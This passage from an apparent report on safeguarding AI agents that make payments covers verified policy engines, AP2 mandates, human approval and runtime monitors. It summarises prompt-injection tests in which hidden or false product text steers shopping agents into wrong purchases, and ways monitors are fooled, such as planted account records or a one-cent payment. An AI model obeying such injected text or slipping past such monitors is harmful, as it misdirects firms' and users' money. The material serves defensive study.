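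Cedar's simplicity makes it easy to analyse but also prevents it from keeping a running total. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that this limits Cedar's use where a decision depends on earlier actions. A Cedar rule could compare the week's spending with a $5,000 limit if another program supplied the total. But two simultaneous payments could then cause an overspend through that program, and no proof about Cedar would cover it. AWS enforces budgets separately, and its *Create a payment session* describes sessions that deny further payments once they expire or reach an optional budget.

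*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) comes closer to the budget proof. Its system has a core written in Lean that tracks permissions which earlier actions use up, and the paper proves properties of the whole monitor, including how it handles failed calls and approvals. Like the budget proof, this proof assumes that requests arrive one at a time. It also relies on unverified Python code to translate between the agent and the core.

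Shivakumar and colleagues treat safety and the agent's ability to finish its work as separate properties. An engine that refused every payment would satisfy the budget rule but leave the agent unable to buy anything. Loosening a rule can also stop a purchase that used to go through. Suppose the firm raises the cap on a single payment to $500 but leaves the weekly budget alone. On Monday the agent buys a $450 chair, which the old cap would have blocked, and on Friday there isn't enough left in the budget for toner. A proof of the budget rule wouldn't reveal this problem, because no limit has been broken.

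### Policies that a language model writes and a verifier checks

Firms may not have anyone who can write a specification. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) gives most of that work to a language model. The model reads a rule in plain language and a description of the agent, then writes a short Python program that allows or denies each action. It also writes the conditions that the program must meet. For the $200 cap, one condition might be that the program allows a payment only if the amount is at most $200.

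The system then asks the user about anything ambiguous, tests the program, and sends it to Nagini, a verifier that tries to prove that the conditions hold for every input. If the proof fails, the language model gets the error and tries again. Once the program passes, it checks the agent's actions before they happen.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench with four models from 2025. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model. With VeriGuard, none did. A simpler defence, which used a language model to check whether each action broke the policy, also stopped every attack, but agents completed fewer of their legitimate tasks with it. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, they completed 68.3%, compared with 85.1% under VeriGuard.

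The proofs probably don't explain VeriGuard's results. When Miculicich and colleagues added its parts one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. But proofs should matter most for rare inputs that a test set doesn't contain, so the experiment couldn't measure their main benefit.

Other results show that a system can be unsafe even when it includes a verified program. In one version, the program's verdict was only a warning and the agent could make a new plan. On average, 11.9% of attacks then succeeded. In separate tests of which users may do what on websites, VeriGuard made the right decision in 95% to 97% of cases. Some errors are likely because language models write the conditions and read the agent's text to find the values that the program checks. If a model read $1,800 as $180, the verified program would approve the payment. A firm can avoid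 this error by taking the amount and payee directly from the tool call. Someone still has to check the conditions, and Miculicich and colleagues say the value of the proof depends on that check.

### Smart contracts

Smart contracts are good candidates for formal verification because they are usually short and follow fixed rules. A firm that pays in stablecoins could put the agent's budget into one. *SoK* describes spending limits of this kind as resistant to tampering but inflexible, since every change requires a blockchain transaction, which incurs a fee and takes time.

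The network runs a smart contract's code as written, so if a programmer typed a limit of 50,000 instead of 5,000, it will enforce 50,000. The contract is verified only if there is also a proof that its code meets a specification.

The budget proof carries over well to Ethereum, which executes transactions in a single order, so two of them can't read the same total at once. A similar fault is still possible if a contract sends $100 first and updates its total afterwards. If the payee is another contract, it can request a further $100 when the money arrives, before the update. The total is still $4,900, so the request passes, and the payee can do this repeatedly. Programmers call this reentrancy. A contract that updates the total before it sends the money avoids the fault, for the same reason that the budget proof needs the check and the update to be one step.

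A proof about the contract's code does not protect against someone who steals the key that controls the contract. Stolen keys and phishing caused a large share of the losses Beyer counted.

### False data and unproved code

A proof about a payment engine doesn't establish that the engine's input data is correct. Suppose the engine provably refuses any payment to an account that isn't on the firm's list of 30 suppliers. If a fraudulent e-mail persuades an employee to change a supplier's bank details on the list, the engine pays the thief and the proof remains valid. Similarly, if the agent pays in a volatile token, a false price can let it exceed its dollar budget even though the budget check is proven correct.

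The engine's protection against paying twice also depends on its data, because it works only if the agent reuses the same identifier when it repeats a request. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* examined 10,152 agent runs and found that agents often repeated effectively the same action, with a fresh identifier for each authorisation, when they couldn't tell whether it had worked.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes tying each authorisation to a lasting record of what the agent has already used, so that a new identifier doesn't create new permission. Without a safeguard like this, the purchasing agent could pay twice for the same printer cartridge and stay within its formally verified budget limit.

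The code around the engine also matters, because an agent that can read the signing key can pay without sending the engine a request. Zhang lists the components that his system relies on, including the operating system, the storage, the Python interpreter and the people who approve actions. An administrator with direct access to the database could alter the records. In the purchasing firm, anyone with that access could reset the week's total to zero. Zhang tested the system and found no unauthorised effects in 119 checks. If those checks were independent samples of real use, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unauthorised effects would be about 2.5%.

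### Proofs of parts and of the whole

In a table comparing defences, *SoK* lists the overhead of formally verifying the agent pipeline as "infeasible". It gives no argument for this, but the assessment seems right for most of what a firm would like to know. The pipeline includes the language model, the pages it reads and tools that other companies run, and nobody has a formal model of the whole system.

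The budget proof avoids this problem by assuming nothing about those parts. If every payment has to pass through the engine, a limit on what the engine admits also limits what the whole agent can spend, including its language model. A firm can therefore prove some statements about the entire system, but only those the engine can check from the request and its own records. The engine can check details such as the amount, the payee's account, the time and the running total, but not whether the office needed the paper.

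## Signed mandates and human approval

Someone at the firm knows whether the office needs paper. If that person's decision is sent with the payment, the companies that handle the money can check the purchase against it. A mandate is a record of that decision with a digital signature. Software creates the signature by combining the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the record has changed.

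Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) around such records. AP2 launched in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. It then had an intent mandate for the user's request, a cart mandate for the basket and a payment mandate. Version 0.2, which AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes, has two types. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that process the payment. Either can be closed, authorising one finished basket, or open, setting conditions for a later purchase. Open mandates serve roughly the same purpose as the old intent mandate.

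### AP2 with the user present

Suppose the office manager asks the purchasing agent for a box of printer paper and stays to approve the payment. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent finds the paper, puts it in a basket at $38 and goes to the checkout.
2. The supplier signs the finished basket, with its items and price.
3. The agent asks the credential provider, the company that holds the firm's card details, which cards it can use, and picks one.
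4. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the *trusted surface*, an approval screen that no language model may run.
5. The manager reads the details there and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates.
6. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, a substitute for the card details.
7. The agent gives the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier, which compares the mandate with the basket it signed and starts the payment.
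8. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. Signed receipts then go back to the agent.

Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the supplier's signed basket. A different basket would produce a different hash, so nobody can use the manager's approval of $38 paper to pay for a $180 chair. UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, also requires the Checkout Mandate to include the merchant's signature, so the signature on the mandate covers the merchant's signature too.

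The trusted surface has to run on ordinary code because a misled agent could otherwise show the manager one basket and submit another. AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key, instead of the user's, after the user approves. The supplier then has to trust that the company really asked the user.

### AP2 with the user absent

The purchasing agent makes 100 payments a week, so its manager won't be present for most of them. With AP2, the manager could sign open mandates on Monday that let the agent buy one box of paper by Friday for at most $50, choosing between two named products and two suppliers. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds one of the products for $38 on Wednesday, it signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. If the supplier or the credential provider can't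 tell whether the purchase meets a condition, it can return an error that brings the manager back to approve the finished basket.

AP2 defines conditions on merchants, items, amounts, cards and dates. It also defines a total budget for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly. Whoever checks that budget has to keep a record of earlier payments, as the firm's own policy engine does.

The conditions on items are weaker than they look. They are lists of product identifiers, so the manager has to decide in advance which products are acceptable. The agent also can't split one list across several orders. The merchant checks these conditions. The credential provider checks the conditions on payment, such as the payee and the amount, but the rules don't require it to examine the basket. A dishonest supplier that had misled the agent would therefore also confirm that the basket met the manager's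 conditions. If it let a forbidden item through, the records would reveal the breach only after someone disputed the purchase.

### ChatGPT Wallet and the card networks

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. The user first adds a card, and the bank may require a one-time check, according to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*. The user can then ask a *dot*, as OpenAI calls its personal agents, to buy something, and the dot finds the product and prepares the checkout. Before the dot pays, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the selected card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The dot uses this number at the merchant's ordinary checkout, and the charge appears on the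 real card.

Neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card number, so a hostile page can't get it from the agent. OpenAI also keeps a record of what the user authorised. An approved purchase can still fail. Help Net Security reports that merchants' fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases by agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* advises users to look for the retailer's confirmation.

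OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product categories and time, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Business Today describes spending limits as already available, but Hindustan Times says they aren't part of the first rollout. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) reports that users must approve every transaction.

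In ChatGPT Wallet, Visa, Mastercard and American Express each issue the substitute numbers for their own cards. Elsewhere, the buyer in Visa's July transaction between businesses set limits beforehand, and the agent paid within them. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent instead produces proof of what a user authorised. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) class Verifiable Intent as evidence for disputes, because it can't prevent the payment.

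### What a valid signature proves

If all the signatures on an AP2 purchase are valid, they show which keys approved the basket and the payment, and that nobody altered either afterwards. If the user was absent, they also show which conditions the user had set. Anyone settling a dispute can repeat the checks, so the mandates would quickly resolve a case where a supplier charged $83 for the $38 paper.

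The signatures don't show that the agent understood the request or chose well. Suppose the manager wanted recycled paper, but the agent ordered ordinary paper and the manager approved it without noticing. The records would prove that the manager had authorised ordinary paper. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget, but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised every payment and every merchant provided what was booked, which leaves open who should bear the loss.

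An attacker can exploit the same gap by changing what the agent reads before anyone signs. *Beyond the Mandate* lists 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rates eight of them as high in at least one way of deploying it. It demonstrates all eight on a test system built for the study, because no complete public deployment existed.

### Tests of AP2 with manipulated product text

For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2's original design and asked it for basketball shoes. In ten trials with ordinary product descriptions, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. When one product's description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and the mandates stayed valid. With only ten trials, the true rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The experiment measured only the ranking, so a user could still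 have picked another pair. In six of the ten trials, the top product clearly conflicted with the request, so an attentive user might have noticed.

Louck and colleagues ran larger tests on AP2's own sample code, version 0.2, with invented users and a dishonest merchant. They tried three kinds of manipulated product text:

| Effect on the agent | Trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
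| It looked up another user's payment details | 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| It produced a basket that didn't match the listing | 50 | 56% | 42–69% |
| It recommended a more expensive product because of a false claim | 90 | 73% | 63–81% |

The altered baskets still passed AP2's signature checks. The recommendations were harder to detect because each product was on sale at the price shown, and the text contained a false claim rather than an instruction.

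The three rates aren't directly comparable. The first two come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model AP2's sample agents used by default, and the last comes from its successor. On the older model, false claims worked only 23% of the time. The first two rates were also measured after Louck and colleagues had reworded the attacks over three rounds, during which success rose from 32% to 90% for payment details and from 14% to 56% for baskets.

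Choosing another model can make false claims much less likely to succeed, but price and size are poor guides to which model to choose. False claims succeeded between 23% and 73% of the time on 17 Google models, including large ones, and 41% of the time on GPT-5.5. They succeeded only 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5, in part because it checked availability with the merchant. Results also depend on how the text reaches the model. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the testers pasted it into the chat, but it followed the most effective wordings in all 12 trials when it read the claim on a web page.

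AP2's designers don't expect to prevent prompt injection, and its security documentation relies on the conditions in mandates to limit the damage. But the sample agent for users who are present leaves those conditions empty, and a check against an empty list finds no violations. Louck and colleagues therefore checked manipulated purchases from 27 models against two of AP2's conditions. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 payments to the wrong account. A price ceiling set at the displayed price rejected all 534 inflated charges, but none of the 597 baskets in which the merchant had added an item without changing the total. A tight ceiling also stopped all 567 purchases of a more expensive product, while a generous one let them through. The firm's $200 cap is far above the price of a $38 box of paper, so it could allow the same kind of substitution.

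These tests used sample code and had no human participants, so they show which purchases would reach an approval screen but not how many of them a person would approve.

### What a person can see before approving

ChatGPT Wallet shows the merchant, the items, the total and the card. If the purchasing agent's manager saw the same details, some errors would be easy to notice and others almost impossible:

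| Error | What the manager would see |
|---|---|
| $3,800 instead of $38 | A total that is plainly wrong |
| A $180 fee to a fake supplier | An unfamiliar merchant |
| Paper at twice the normal price | The price, which looks wrong only to someone who knows the usual one |
| A second order for the same toner | An ordinary order, unless the manager remembers the first |
| A dearer product chosen because of a false claim | The chosen product, without the cheaper one |
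| A known supplier with a thief's bank details | The right name |

A better screen could also show the last price the firm paid, the date of the last similar order and a warning when the bank account is new. This information should come from the firm's own records, because if the agent wrote the summary, a hostile page that misled the agent could mislead the manager too.

A manager who stops reading will miss even errors visible on the screen. People who have approved hundreds of correct requests may start to approve new ones automatically, a problem known as approval fatigue. In the earlier example with hostile material, about 0.9% of payments were wrong, so the manager would see about 111 correct requests for every wrong one.

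Louck and colleagues propose asking the user less often, only when the agent has chosen something more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request. Their software flagged all 68 manipulated baskets in their test, but this was almost guaranteed because all the attacks promoted more expensive products. Of 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product, it prompted the user for all 16 that didn't state a budget and for none of the eight that did.

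They argue that stating a budget removes these unnecessary questions without reducing protection. That seems too optimistic, because if a stated budget counts as permission, an attack that stays within it won't trigger a question either. With a $200 budget, the agent could pay $150 for paper instead of $38 without asking the user. They also acknowledge that the method fails if users approve automatically, which their experiment couldn't measure.

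### Approving every payment or only some

Suppose eight of the purchasing agent's 100 weekly payments exceed $100, and these average $140. Suppose also that two of the smaller payments go to new payees, and that a proper check takes two minutes. The firm could choose among three rules:

| Payments that need approval | Requests a week | Time a week | $180 fee to a fake supplier | $95 fee to a fake supplier | Known supplier overcharges by $20 on a $38 order |
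|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 3 h 20 min | Manager sees it | Manager sees it | Manager sees it |
| Above $100 | 8 | 16 min | Manager sees it | Goes through | Goes through |
| Above $100 or to a new payee | 10 | 20 min | Manager sees it | Manager sees it | Goes through |

Asking the manager to approve only payments above $100 saves three hours a week, but the manager then sees only $1,120 of the $4,000 the agent spends. A thief who knows or guesses the threshold can ask for $95 instead of $180. Even without an attack, the agent might get around the rule by splitting a $180 order into two of $90 because small payments go through faster. To prevent that, the policy engine can add up the day's payments to each payee before it applies the threshold.

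Asking the manager about new payees as well adds only two requests a week and alerts the manager to the $95 fee. The engine has to identify payees by bank account rather than name, as it does with a list of approved payees. This rule still misses overcharging by suppliers the firm already uses.

Whether approving everything stops more bad payments depends on how much the manager's attention suffers. Let s be the share of bad payments that a selective rule sends to the manager, and d the share of those that the manager rejects. Let D be the share of all bad payments that the manager would reject if every payment needed approval. The selective rule stops more of them if

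s × d > D

If the rule sends the manager 60% of bad payments and the manager rejects 90% of those, 54% of all bad payments are stopped. Requiring approval for every payment would be better only if the manager could still recognise more than 54% of the bad ones among 100 requests a week. A careful manager might do this in the first week but is less likely to by the fortieth.

The firm can measure how often the manager approves bad requests by adding a few fake ones to the queue, with software that makes sure they are never paid. If the manager approves half of the fake requests, the firm shouldn't count on approval to stop more than about half of similar frauds.

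### Approval and the purpose of delegation

In OpenAI's launch design, the main safeguard is the user's approval of each purchase. CIOL gives reasons for this caution, including changing prices, delivery conditions and possible mistakes. Approval also lets OpenAI learn how its agents behave before it gives them more freedom. The user can stop an obvious mistake, such as an order for 40 boxes of paper, before any money moves.

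Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, argues that this safeguard won't last and shouldn't. She calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent". Her objection is strongest when the user can't be available at the time of purchase. In AP2's example, an agent buys two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for up to $1,000. If it had to wait for the user to wake up, the tickets might sell out.

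For office supplies, she probably overstates the case. If finding and ordering an item takes a person ten minutes, 100 purchases a week take nearly 17 hours. An agent that reduces this to three hours and 20 minutes of checking still saves more than 13 hours. But if the manager approves everything without reading it, the firm gets the delay of human approval and little of the protection.

Wagman proposes instead that users approve richer instructions in advance. A mandate would record the user's priorities, acceptable trade-offs, and when the agent must ask first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". It would be much more informative than a price limit, but somebody has to be able to check whether a purchase complies with it. AP2 allows new kinds of conditions only if each comes with a precise method of evaluation, and it requires ordinary code to do the checking. The condition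 about refunds could work if merchants marked nonrefundable offers in a field that software can read. A wish for a hotel that is close to the beach and worth the money is much harder to express this way. If a language model judged whether a hotel qualified, the hotel's web page could mislead that model too.

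## Runtime monitors: enforcing rules and detecting suspect payments

A manager can review only a limited number of approval requests, and a spending limit doesn't depend on what led the agent to pay. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the agent's actions as they happen and can allow, block, alter or report them. The firm's policy engine is a simple monitor that compares each requested payment with written rules. Other monitors also record what the agent read and did beforehand, so they can treat two identical payments differently. Some monitors enforce exact rules, while others estimate how suspicious a payment looks.

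### Rules that a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider considered a monitor that can only halt the program, and must decide whether to do so based on the program's actions so far and its next action. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens" that are broken at a definite point in the program's run.

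The rule that the agent never pays more than $200 at once is a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent when it requests a larger payment, before the payment is made. The rule that the agent eventually pays every invoice it accepts is not a safety property, because there is never a point at which the agent has definitely broken it. Even after a year, the agent could still pay an overdue invoice the next day. Halting the agent would ensure that the invoice stays unpaid.

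A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce every safety property either. A rule that the agent must pay an invoice within 30 days is a safety property, because the monitor can detect a breach on day 31. But the monitor can't prevent the breach, since halting the agent on day 30 wouldn't pay the invoice.

A monitor cannot enforce other rules because they depend on what the agent would have done under different conditions. For example, a firm may want hostile text never to influence the agent's choice of supplier. The trace shows which page the agent read and where it bought the paper, but not where it would have bought the paper without reading that page. The monitor has to enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on paying any account number that came from a web page, which will block some harmless payments.

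Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied more powerful monitors in *Edit Automata* (2005). An edit automaton can suppress an action while the program continues, and it can insert actions of its own. Suppose the firm requires the agent to pay for everything it orders. Just after an order, the trace breaks this rule, but a later payment would repair it, so the rule isn't a safety property. An edit automaton can hold the order back until the agent pays and then release both, so an order the agent never pays for doesn't reach the supplier.

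This works only if the monitor can delay an action without disrupting the task. A supplier may need an order before it can issue an invoice, so if the monitor holds the order back, the agent will have nothing to pay. No monitor can suppress a payment that has already settled. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor that checks rules about the sequence and history of an agent's actions, notes that later work on enforcement has gone beyond halting, and most monitors for language-model agents also do more than halt.

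### An account number from an untrusted message

Consider the rule that the purchasing agent may never pay an account number that first appeared in an untrusted message. To enforce it, the monitor records every account number the agent comes across and where it first appeared:

| Step | The agent's action | The monitor's record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the firm's supplier list | Account ending 4417: trusted | Allow |
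| 2 | Reads an e-mail that gives "new bank details" for the same supplier | Account ending 9902: untrusted | Allow |
| 3 | Asks to pay $38 to 4417 | No change | Allow |
| 4 | Asks to pay $180 to 9902 | No change | Block |

Reading the e-mail breaks no rule, so the breach would come only at step 4, even though the payment is below the $200 cap. The monitor can still prevent it at that point, and doesn't have to judge whether the e-mail is fraudulent.

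The rule would also permanently block a supplier's genuine change of bank account, because nothing that happens later can change where the account number first appeared. A usable version would need an exception for accounts that a person at the firm has since confirmed, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a similar rule on recorded runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks. It flags any transfer to an account that hasn't appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the user's account data. They compared it with a broader rule that, on these recordings, flags transfers to anyone:

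| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Flag transfers to unknown accounts | 70.0% | 24.0% |

There were only 25 good runs, so the narrower rule's true false-alarm rate could be from about 11% to 43%. In a larger set of 700 good runs from many models, the narrower rule cleared 75 that the broader rule had flagged. Some false alarms remain because legitimate tasks can also involve new payees. The purchasing agent pays new payees only a few times in 100 payments, so it would probably cause fewer false alarms.

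Attackers can also target the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues added a line formatted like an account record, naming the attacker's account, to each flagged run. In 94% of the banking runs, the monitor then treated the account as known. They fixed this by making the monitor trust an account number only if a lookup by the agent had returned it. None of the planted lines worked against the new rule. On runs without a planted line, the monitor flagged the same ones as before.

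A thief might still get around the rule by sending the firm one cent. The next genuine lookup would then list the thief's account as a past sender, and the rule counts past senders as trusted. The firm would do better to trust only accounts on its own supplier list.

### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the event is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the language model reconsider.

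Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on programs, household robots and self-driving cars, but not on payments. In the programming test, the agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report over 90%, which matches their counts without two categories where the code turned out not to contain the intended fault. Reviewers then judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

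The robot agent carried out as many as 79% of the hazardous instructions in some categories without the rules, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a condition took less than three milliseconds on average, which is negligible for a programming task that takes 25 seconds. If a rule requires an answer from the user, the delay depends on how soon the user responds.

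The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test sets, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would catch dangers that nobody has described. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 71% of the hazards in the remaining robot tasks. Some model-written rules were too narrow, such as one for code that recognised only the sensitive files named in its examples. Others were too broad, including one that stopped the robot from pouring any liquid, even to water a plant. Payment rules that a model wrote from last year's frauds might similarly block only the account numbers used in those frauds and miss thefts that use other accounts.

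### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tailors the rules to each task. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, and the monitor blocks everything else. For an order of printer paper, the list might permit payments of up to $50 to two suppliers' accounts.

The language model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules permit nothing extra, they take effect automatically. Otherwise they need approval. The e-mail about new bank details might lead the model to propose adding account 9902, but a person could refuse this extra permission.

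In tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every extra permission to imitate a careless user, so the solver doesn't explain these results. Most of the benefit came from the first set of rules, which alone reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

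When a person reviewed the initial rules and every extra permission, no attack succeeded. But the testers assumed that the reviewer would refuse to add a malicious account, and a busy manager might approve one. The reviewer's workload should be manageable, since only 6% of proposed changes needed approval.

Progent can't prevent an attack that stays within the permissions for the task. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests because hostile text promoted a different but legitimate hotel. Similarly, a page could persuade the purchasing agent to buy overpriced paper from an approved supplier. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them by hand.

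### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) prevents hostile text from changing the agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task. Another reads the untrusted pages and e-mails, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as a price. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

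A hostile e-mail therefore can't add a payment to the program, but it can change a value, such as an account number. The policy can refuse to pay an account that came from an e-mail. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a policy that rejects a transfer if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. This would be too strict for the purchasing agent, which gets nearly every price from a supplier's page. The firm could accept untrusted amounts below the cap and still require the account number to come from a trusted source.

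CaMeL's policies can block a lot of useful work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning them on halved the share of AgentDojo banking tasks the agent completed. This is probably because a legitimate banking task may require the agent to pay an account named in a bill or message. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task required 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output with CaMeL as with no defence, which adds to the cost and probably to the delay. The program also has to cover in advance what the agent will read. If a supplier is out of recycled paper and the program has no step for that case, the agent can't choose a substitute.

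Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak through a step that the program skips. Suppose the program sets a value to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the account balance is low. CaMeL labels the value as secret only if that change happens. If the balance is high, the value stays "rich" without a label, and the agent can e-mail it to an outsider. The trace contains no action that moved the secret into the value, so a monitor can't enforce a rule against this kind of leak from a single trace.

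Several 2026 systems build on CaMeL or offer an alternative:

- Garby and colleagues proved that their own system tracks such influences correctly. An agent built on it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.
- *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports results similar to CaMeL's in completed tasks, without the need for separate planning and reading models. In the one attack that counted as successful, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's.
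- CaMeLoT examines the whole program before it runs. It can therefore check rules about what must eventually happen, such as closing every ticket that the agent opens. It simplifies loops to do this, so it may reject some safe programs.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested checks at the point of action on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and found no significant effect.

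### Fraud scores and model judges

No set of rules covers every bad payment. An unnecessary second order for toner from a known supplier might not break any of the firm's rules, but a monitor could still flag it as suspect.

Fraud-scoring software detects suspect payments from patterns in past ones. It uses features such as the amount, the time of day, how long the firm has dealt with the payee and how many payments came in the last hour. A statistical model, trained on payments that people have labelled good or fraudulent, combines these features into a score. The firm chooses a threshold above which a payment is suspect. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more good payments. A model trained on human buyers may work poorly for agents, because an agent might legitimately make ten payments in a minute at three in the morning.

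A judge is a second language model that checks whether the proposed payment fits the user's instruction. If the office manager asked for paper and the agent wants to pay a verification fee, a judge could detect the mismatch without a written rule about fees.

If the judge reads the same hostile page as the agent, the page may mislead both, especially if both use the same underlying model. A detector that screens for hostile text beforehand may not solve this. Shi and colleagues tested three such detectors on AgentDojo and found that they missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

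The firm can instead keep the page from the judge. Progent does this for one decision, whether the rules might need to change. The model that makes this decision reads the user's request and the latest tool call, but not what the call returned. However, a judge without the supplier's e-mail has no evidence that recycled paper is out of stock, so it may reject a sensible substitute. The firm could add facts from its own records, such as the last price it paid and the age of the payee's account. These would help the judge check prices and payees, but not stock.

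### How many alarms are real

If a detector catches 95% of bad payments and flags 1% of good ones, but only one payment in 10,000 is bad, fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

Let π be the share of payments that are bad, D the share of bad payments that the detector flags, and F the share of good payments that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is:

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here are the results for a million payments, at one bad payment in 10,000 and at the rate of about 0.9% from the earlier example with hostile pages:

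| | 1 in 10,000 bad | 0.9% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments | 100 | 9,000 |
| Bad payments flagged | 95 | 8,550 |
| Good payments flagged | 9,999 | 9,910 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 46% |

The number of false alarms is almost the same in both cases, but there are few real alarms when fraud is rare.

Catching more of the bad payments would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false. If one payment in 10,000 is bad and a detector flags 1% of good payments, 99 of every 100 alarms would be false even if it caught every bad payment. Reducing the share of good payments flagged to 0.1% would help much more, as nearly 9% of alarms would then be real.

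The purchasing agent makes about 5,200 payments a year. At the lower rate of fraud, the firm would get about 52 false alarms a year and one real alarm about every two years. If each check takes two minutes, checking the false alarms takes less than two hours a year, which the firm can easily spare. A card company that handled 100 million payments a day would get a million false alarms daily. For the small firm, the greater danger is that a manager who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row will dismiss the real one too.

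Acting only when two detectors both flag a payment can reduce false alarms. If each had the rates above and their errors were independent, together they would catch 90% of bad payments and flag only one good payment in 10,000. Even with fraud at one in 10,000, nearly half of the alarms would be real. But errors are rarely independent. An unusual but legitimate purchase, such as a tent for the summer party, may look suspicious to both a fraud score and a judge.

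Detectors this accurate may also be hard to find. The example detector is 95 times as likely to flag a bad payment as a good one. In the AgentDojo tests, the rule about unknown accounts was only about three times as likely to flag a successful attack as a good run.

### CUSUM and slow changes

Some problems don't show in any single payment. If a thief takes an extra $400 a week in small amounts, each payment looks ordinary, and total spending of about $4,400 is still below the weekly limit. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method for finding such small, lasting changes.

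The firm normally spends $4,000 a week, with a standard deviation of $400. To detect an extra $400, it can set a reference value halfway between normal spending and spending with the theft, at $4,200. Let x be this week's spending and S the running sum, which starts at zero. Each week, the monitor calculates:

new S = max(0, old S + x − $4,200)

The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, here $2,000. In normal weeks, x is usually below the reference value, so S stays near zero. The maximum in the formula stops S from becoming negative. Without it, a month of low spending could push S well below zero, and a thief could then take more before the alarm went off.

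| Week | Spending | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,100 | $0 |
| 2 | $4,500 | $300 |
| 3 | $4,350 | $450 |
| 4 | $4,700 | $950 |
| 5 | $4,150 | $900 |
| 6 | $4,600 | $1,300 |
| 7 | $4,550 | $1,650 |
| 8 | $4,600 | $2,050: alarm |

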